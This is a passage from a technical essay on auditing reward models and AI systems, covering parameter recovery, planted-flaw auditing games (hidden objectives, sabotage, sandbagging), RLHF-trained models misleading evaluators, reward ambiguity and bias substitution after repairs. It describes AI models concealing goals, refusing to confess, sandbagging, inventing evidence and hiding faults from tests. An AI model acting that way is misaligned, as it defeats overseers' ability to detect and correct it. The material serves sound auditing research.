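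None of this tests whether the model describes the real world well, because the model itself generated every dataset. The first golf model could have produced a perfectly flat histogram even though it had no term for putting speed.

A simpler check, parameter recovery, compares estimates from simulated data directly with the true values used to generate it, so a researcher can run it before collecting any real data. *Probing the SEU Model* (Helzner, 2026) applies it to a model with a sensitivity parameter, which measures how closely a decision maker's choices follow expected utility. Across 50 simulated datasets, the 90% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value 90% of the time. Other parameters were estimated poorly because different combinations of them predict nearly the same choices. Doubling the number of decisions from 25 to 50 cut the typical error in sensitivity from 1.17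 to 0.79 but hardly improved the estimated utilities.

### The toxin experiment

Gelman and colleagues give an example in *Statistical Workflow* of a model that fits its data well and then fails on data simulated from itself. Researchers gave 20 rats a toxin, five at each of four doses, and 0, 1, 3 and 5 rats died. The model was a logistic regression,

P(death) = σ(a + b × log dose)

with flat priors on a and b. The fitted curve passed close to all four death rates, with a = 1.2 and b = 10.5. Gelman and colleagues took these values as the truth, simulated new deaths and refitted the model. The first attempt recovered both values within its stated uncertainty. But when they repeated this 100 times, the computation occasionally broke down, in one case with an average slope of about 95,000.

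One simulated dataset had 0, 0, 3 and 5 deaths, so the third dose was the only one at which some rats died and others survived. A curve can pass through 60% at that dose and be arbitrarily steep, and a steeper curve fits the other doses better. Neither the data nor the flat prior therefore put an upper limit on the slope. The real experiment had two doses with mixed results, which ruled out extreme slopes.

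That was partly luck. At the fitted values, the chance that no rat dies at the second dose is 51%, and more than half of all simulated datasets have fewer than two doses with mixed results. Some of the runs that looked fine probably had the same defect. Gelman and colleagues fixed it by putting normal priors with standard deviation 5 on both parameters and requiring the slope to be positive. On the real data, this lowered the estimated slope from 10.5 to 6.4.

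Bradley-Terry training has a similar weakness. If one person judged a pair of answers once, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, whether the true gap is 2 points or 20. Only similar pairs with the opposite result, or stopping training, limit the gap. To find out how much this matters, a developer could simulate choices from known scores, much as Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, train a new reward model on those choices, and compare its score gaps with the known ones.

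### Planting a flaw

To test a whole audit, one team plants a flaw in some models and leaves others clean, and an auditor who doesn't know which is which examines them all. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that the auditor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean ones that the auditor flags. Both rates affect how much a flag can be trusted. Suppose an audit has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 50 models in 1,000 are flawed. It will flag 40 flawed models and 95 clean ones, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being flawed.

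For a reward model, the planted flaw could be a bonus for answers that mention a certain brand, when people don't care about the brand. The auditor collects human choices on 400 pairs of otherwise equal answers, where one answer in each pair mentions the brand. With a bonus of 0.5 points, the reward model predicts that people will choose the answer with the brand 62% of the time, but they choose it about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A test at the 5% level will almost always detect this bias. With a bonus of 0.1 points, the prediction is 52.5%, and the same test will detect the bias only 17% of the time. Varying the bonus shows how small a bias the audit can find. If the audit tests many features, correcting for multiple testing will lower these detection rates.

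Researchers have tested single methods this way, as Reber and colleagues did with their double rewrites. Most published tests of whole audits have used chatbots, but the lessons also apply to reward models and world models.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), concerned reward models indirectly. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

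Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no training data. After an open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The key step was finding the few training documents about reward models. One researcher did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal states into features that people can often label. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt worked equally well. Such documents wouldn't exist for most natural flaws, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. All four teams investigated the same flawed model,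 so the game can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

*Diff Mining* (2026) tested an easier method on a model that had 52 such false beliefs and had been trained to hide them. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The tokens that stood out pointed to individual beliefs, and several were "AI", the theme the beliefs shared.

### Detection rates in later tests

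Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, so later tests mostly use language models as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and was trained not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

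Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models that had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine a network's internal states helped with the first kind of model but, on average, slightly hurt results with the second. Sometimes the auditor was at fault rather than the tool. The auditor never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

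A run counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right, so wrong guesses did not count against it. In practice, an auditor with nine wrong suspicions would waste a lot of time and might damage a sound model by trying to repair it.

Tests that included benign models have had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. Working with an automated auditor, the researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were obscured by summaries and averages over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025),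 a team classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones. With further methods, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

Both tests are too small to give precise rates. At 95% confidence, the true hit rate could be as low as 37% after catching three flawed models out of three, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 78% after flagging neither of two benign models. Also, the saboteurs in the first test had not been trained to hide, whereas the benign models in the second had been designed to look suspicious.

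Repeating an automated audit can make false alarms more likely. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an auditor examined models with planted preferences for owls and for the soft drink Fanta. In about 25% of sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If sessions are independent and an auditor flags a model whenever any of ten sessions reports a bias, this error alone would cause a false alarm about 94% of the time. The researchers instead count how many sessions report the same preference. This filters out isolated mistakes but not recurring ones like this, so the auditor should also run the sessions on the original model to check whether it reports the same bias there.

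### Checking the audit's own statistics

Detection rates can seem more precise than they are if the analysis treats every run as independent. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 896 times, which would give the 35.5% rate a standard error of 1.6 points if the runs were independent. But the auditor using ordinary chat found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, testing 14 behaviours gives a standard error of about 8 points for the rate across behaviours in general. This variation affects comparisons between tools less, because every tool was tested on the same behaviours.

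The usual remedy is a hierarchical model, which gives each behaviour its own success rate and estimates how much the rates vary. HiBayES, a package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models to the results of AI evaluations. Its *Checkers* documentation lists checks to run before and after fitting. Beforehand, the user approves or rejects the priors based on data simulated from them. Afterwards, the package checks the computation, and the user compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model.

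One of the automatic checks is R-hat, which compares several independent runs of the fitting algorithm and is close to 1 when they agree. HiBayES requires a value below 1.01. In the toxin example, R-hat reached 1.48 when the computation broke down, so the check would have caught the failure. But it covers only the fit to the data at hand, and Gelman and colleagues discovered the weakness by fitting simulated data. The package's built-in checks don't include simulation-based calibration or parameter recovery, though users can add their own.

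Grading errors can also inflate the success rate. In AuditBench, a language model decided whether any of the ten guesses matched the planted behaviour. If such a grader had an independent 2% chance of accepting each wrong guess, about 18% of runs with ten wrong guesses would count as successes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes uncorrected scores from language-model judges, and results reported without uncertainty estimates, as the status quo in AI evaluation.

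Software engineers rerun their tests automatically after every change to a program. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same for statistical models in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*. They took 17 checks from McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* and gave each one a pass/fail rule, whereas the book mostly relies on looking at graphs. One check is parameter recovery. Another tests whether the data narrowed the prior at all, which would catch a program that ignored the data.

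These tests use random simulations, so the same model could pass one run and fail another. Jarma and colleagues paired the checks with suitable models from a collection of 59 and ran each of the 123 pairs 200 times. Only six pairs gave inconsistent verdicts, all involving complicated models.

They then planted bugs with a standard tool that makes small changes to code, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. Most of the 3,797 altered models crashed. Most of those that ran gave practically the same distributions as before, and most of the 17 checks flagged none of the models that ran. This is only weak evidence against the checks, because they had worked on models with typical statistical mistakes and the planted bugs were the wrong kind for testing them.

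### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The same could be true of planted flaws in AI models. A natural flaw comes from training on a huge mixture of data, whereas researchers usually plant one by briefly training a finished model on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this leaves an obvious mark. The paper compared the internal states of 33 such models with those of the originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When the differences were translated into words, the words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model taught false facts about baking, they included "culinary". An automated auditor with this information scored more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the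 mark, though sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal states. The most realistic method, which altered part of the model's original preference-training data instead of adding a separate stage at the end, often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally harder still. Otherwise, no method was consistently easiest or hardest across quirks and detection techniques.

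A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one, because crude training damages the model. A chatbot that has learned to answer only "yes" or "no" can't explain its decisions to an auditor. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning and measured how much ability each had kept. Among models biased by patients' gender, those that still chatted well showed less of the bias in their internal states (a rank correlation of −0.40). Among models biased by race, those that had kept more medical knowledge showed more of the bias (+0.49). Something else about the training may explain these correlations, but they don't support using a single correction factor for planted flaws.

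A detection rate therefore applies only to one kind of flaw planted in one way. An auditor should plant the same flaw by several methods and report the lowest rate along with the average. For a reward model, the realistic method is also easy. The developer relabels a small share of the original preference pairs, perhaps 2%, so that the brand wins more often than people would choose it, then trains from scratch on the whole dataset. A second reward model, trained on the unchanged labels, is the clean comparison.

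## What these checks cannot detect

Catching every planted flaw shows only that an audit works on the flaws somebody thought to plant. The audit can still miss errors in the human judgments used as the standard, because a model that shares those errors can agree with the standard perfectly. It can also miss flaws that appear only in answers a policy starts to give after training, because the auditor may never have sampled those answers.

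### Errors that raters and model share

Suppose people prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth 70% of the time because they have no time to look up the facts. A reward model that has learned this preference perfectly scores the falsehood 0.85 points higher, predicts the 70% rate, and passes the predictive check. Training then amplifies this preference. If the reference policy gives the hedged truth 99% of the time and the falsehood 1%, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives the falsehood 98% of the time.

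*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this kind of effect with real evaluators. A small Llama model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The researchers trained the Llama model against a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. Training barely changed the Llama model's accuracy, but evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

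A second experiment used programming problems. In a pilot study, the evaluators had tested each program with only two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at 0.49. An auditor who compared rewards with human verdicts would therefore have ranked the flawed reward above a perfect one. After training, evaluators misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3%.

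Raters and reward models are also both biased against hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters did not favor emphatic wording either, and they were also biased against hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' preference for flattery similarly mirrors people's. Comparing reward models' choices with people's would not flag either bias.

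A conditional query can expose some shared errors because it doesn't need human votes. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The models tended to prefer the version with the higher score, even though the score doesn't affect the answer's accuracy. The query can detect this preference, but the auditor still has to decide whether it is a fault.

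The best remedy is a standard that doesn't depend on hurried raters. Wen and colleagues had one, because readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions and each program had a full set of tests. They also found fewer side effects when they trained on true correctness. For open-ended answers, a better standard is harder to get. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors affected raters' overall scores much less than refusals did. Asking about accuracy separately helps only partly, since raters who dislike an answer may also report errors that aren't there. Experts may also disagree with each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same chatbot responses with a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the study used interviews to trace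 the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks.

### Rewards that fit the same choices

Preference data can leave the reward undetermined even if the raters are perfect. Suppose every correct answer in the data cites a source and no wrong answer does. One reward gives two points for being correct, and another gives two points for citing a source. Both rewards predict the same preference probability for every pair, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

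The two rewards can produce opposite policies. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a correct answer without a source or a wrong answer with an invented source. With β = 0.5, the first reward produces a policy that gives the correct answer 98% of the time, and the second produces one that gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards each kind of data cannot rule out, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. It also shows that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones.

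Suppose a delivery robot can arrive early, on time or not at all. One reward gives these outcomes 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. A rater who never makes mistakes would make the same choices between outcomes under both. Suppose the robot must then choose between a safe route, which always gets it there on time, and a gamble with equal chances of arriving early and not arriving. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.5 in both cases, so the robot should take the safe route under the first reward and the gamble under the second.

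If a rater made mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their choices would distinguish the two rewards. They would choose early over on time 52% of the time under the first reward and 71% under the second. But this extra information comes entirely from the exact rates of mistakes, and people don't match the formula exactly.

Demonstrations leave a different ambiguity, which matters when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose that pushing a cup leaves it on the shelf half the time and knocks it to the floor the other half. A reward of +1 for the shelf and −1 for the floor averages zero per push, and so does the reverse. A demonstrator who considers only average reward would behave the same under both. On a stickier shelf, where the cup stays put 90% of the time, a push averages 0.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second.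 Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such data could assign any average value to actions whose results differ in the new environment. Comparisons of video clips would distinguish the two rewards in this example, because the rater sees where the cup lands.

They also point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores is harmless for this reason. When ambiguity matters, combining two kinds of data helps if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so the researchers suggest collecting data in several environments.

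In the cited-sources example, the developer needs human judgments on correct answers without sources and wrong answers with them. An auditor can add a source to an answer and rescore it to find out which reward the network has learned. A distribution over rewards, like the one in *The Alignment Auditor*, could also show that the data did not determine the reward.

### Models that pass the same check

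Sometimes the data could distinguish two models, but the chosen test quantity doesn't. Suppose half of a set of measurements are −1 and half are +1. A normal distribution fitted to them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It puts 38% of its values between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no measurements. The model still passes if the test quantity is the average log-likelihood under the fitted model. A normal log-likelihood depends on the data only through their squared distances from the mean, and fitting has already matched the average of those.

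Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, give a similar example with two-dimensional data in three clusters. They fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters and checked each on held-out data, using a log-likelihood as the test quantity. All four passed, because a model with too few clusters can widen its clusters to cover the data. The p-values were 0.42 for three clusters and 0.45 for four, which gives no reason to choose one of these models over the other.

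Their remedy is to run one model's check on data simulated from another. If the simulated data pass, that test quantity can't distinguish the two models. Data from the one- and two-cluster models failed the three-cluster model's check, so the third cluster added something. Data from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster added nothing detectable with that test quantity.

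The method compares models with each other, so it cannot show that any of them is right. Two models may also match on one test quantity and differ on another. But an analyst can use the method to see when a check no longer helps to choose between the models.

The same comparison could be useful for reward models, though this is only a proposal. An auditor would simulate choices from each of two reward models and run the other model's predictive check on them. If both sets of choices pass, more pairs of the same kind won't help to choose between the models. The auditor should then look for answers that the two models rank differently and ask people to judge those. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still rank answers differently.

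### When a repair passes the audit

Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model overrates long answers, and the developer subtracts the estimated effect of length from every score. The auditor then confirms that the scores no longer depend on length. This holds for the audit distribution, the set of cases the auditor checks. But the policy will respond to the repaired scores on its own answers, which form a different set, the policy-induced distribution.

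*Reward Bias Substitution* compares the policies that result from the original and repaired scores. The repair succeeds if the true reward rises and no other irrelevant feature changes. If another irrelevant feature changes, such as how confident the answers sound, the bias has moved. The paper calls this a contaminated success if the true reward still rises and bias substitution if it doesn't. If the true reward falls and no other irrelevant feature changes, the repair was an overcorrection. A length penalty might overcorrect by discouraging useful detail as well as padding.

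The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can always separate these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer. Such scores include accuracy, calibration and any correlation with length.

The proof constructs an example in which each answer has three numbers, for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. In the audited answers, the three are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The repair subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.

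In the reference policy's own answers, the features may be correlated. If they are normally distributed with variance 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore has these effects:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

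With β = 1, four reference policies produce the four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the audited answers are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. (The published proof uses positive correlations between length and confidence, which make confidence fall. The paper counts a change in either direction as a moved bias, which seems too broad. With the signs reversed, as in the table, confidence rises and the proof still works.)

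The theorem requires the audited answers to come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as benchmark answers usually do. If they came from the reference policy, an auditor who knew β and the true reward could reweight them to estimate the outcome, as long as the sample covered the optimized policy's answers.

Audit scores can still be informative despite the theorem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimized a policy against each. Benchmark accuracy predicted the policies' results with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

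A companion theorem gives measurements that are sufficient to determine the outcome. The auditor obtains one policy from the original scores and one from the repaired scores, then measures the change in true reward and in every other irrelevant feature. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. Making the measurements is harder because the auditor needs a reliable measure of quality for new answers and a complete list of irrelevant features.

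### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The researchers also tested a repair by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. Each result is an average over four training runs.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
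| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

An auditor who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the repair and missed the fall in TriviaQA accuracy. The fall is large, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 with the strongest penalty and 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. Training without a penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the fall.

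The evidence that the bias moved to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the policy's more confident answers earned higher scores. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way, though the auditor would have missed the harm in either case.

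A second experiment re-examined two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models. One method fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, which means it went from mildly favouring longer answers to more strongly favouring shorter ones. For another, the accuracy of its chosen answers to school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

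The second method, the internal-direction repair by Fein and colleagues, did better. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Three of the paper's researchers had helped develop that method.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the new experiments. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features to show that the bias hadn't moved to one of them. The remaining 13 did not measure how the repair changed the policy's true reward. Many of the repairs may have worked, but none of the 30 works had enough evidence to show a clean success.

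The paper recommends testing each repair with at least two reference policies from different model families, using best-of-n or a short training run. Developers should report correctness and any changes in length, confidence and flattery. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the repair, because changing the spread affects the policy in the same way as changing β.

### A small average error and a large loss

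A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose every answer is worth 0 and scores 0, except one harmful answer that is worth −10 but scores +10. The reference policy gives that answer one time in a million, so the reward model's average error is 0.00002 points. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 99.8% of the time and loses almost ten points of true reward.

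The problem gets worse as the harmful answer gets rarer. If the reference policy gives that answer with probability p, the optimal policy gives it half the time when its score is β × log(1/p). That score is 6.9 points for a probability of one in a million and 13.8 for one in a trillion. Since the answer is worth −10, making it a million times rarer raises the error needed only from 16.9 points to 23.8, but makes that error's contribution to the average about 700,000 times smaller.

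According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that limiting a reward model's average error does not in general guarantee low regret (a true reward close to the best policy's), even with a KL penalty. When the errors are heavy-tailed, high regret is possible with very little KL divergence. Planners exploit rare errors in world models in much the same way.

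A large enough β would prevent the loss in the example. With β = 2, the harmful answer's probability is about 0.01%. But a stronger penalty also limits how much a policy can gain from a good reward model, and the auditor can't tell how strong the penalty needs to be without knowing how large the rare errors are. People judging the policy's answers during training would detect the problem more directly, since the harmful answer would soon become common.

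### Features nobody measured

Even a test on the optimized policy covers only the features that the auditor measures. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends the wording "no substitution within the measured panel", where the panel is the list of those features. It describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used a length penalty with three language models, and the policies' answers still got worse late in training. The remaining fault appeared to be excessive caution, with the policies refusing requests they should have answered. The researchers illustrated this with examples but did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty. A panel of length, confidence and flattery would not have included refusals.

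Automated searches can extend the panel, as the one that found a preference for triple spaces did. The auditor can also measure overall quality, which may fall even when nobody knows which feature is responsible. Measuring quality is the best protection against unlisted faults, but it depends on judges who don't share the reward model's errors.

A listed feature can change without changing its average. If a repair makes half of the answers 100 tokens longer and the other half 100 tokens shorter, average length stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions, which use averages, would miss this. Comparing the whole distribution of lengths would catch it.

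All of these checks also rely on a system behaving the same way in use as it does when tested. A policy that recognizes a test and deliberately hides a fault could pass any of them.

### Which check detects which flaw

The table assumes a large sample and, except for unlisted features, a test quantity that responds to the flaw. "Policy cases only" means the check can detect the flaw only in answers or plans from an optimized policy. Nobody has tested all these combinations, so many entries are judgments based on the arguments and experiments for each flaw. For a world model, the outside standard is a trial in the real environment.

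| Flaw | Comparison with held-out human choices or recordings | Changing one input | Disagreement within an ensemble | Comparison with an outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores too far apart | Detected | Not detected | Not detected | Policy cases only |
| Exaggerated preference for a listed feature | Detected | Detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Error shared by raters and reward model | Not detected | Detected, if the auditor recognizes it as a fault | Not detected | Detected |
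| Wrong reward among several that fit the data | Policy cases only | Detected | Policy cases only | Policy cases only |
| World model mistakes a correlation for an effect | Not detected | Detected, if real outcomes are available | Not detected | Detected |
| Large error on rare answers or plans | Policy cases only | Policy cases only | Policy cases only | Policy cases only |
| Bias moved by a repair | Policy cases only | Policy cases only | Not detected | Policy cases only |
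| Harmful preference for an unlisted feature | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Policy cases only |
| Deliberate concealment during tests | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
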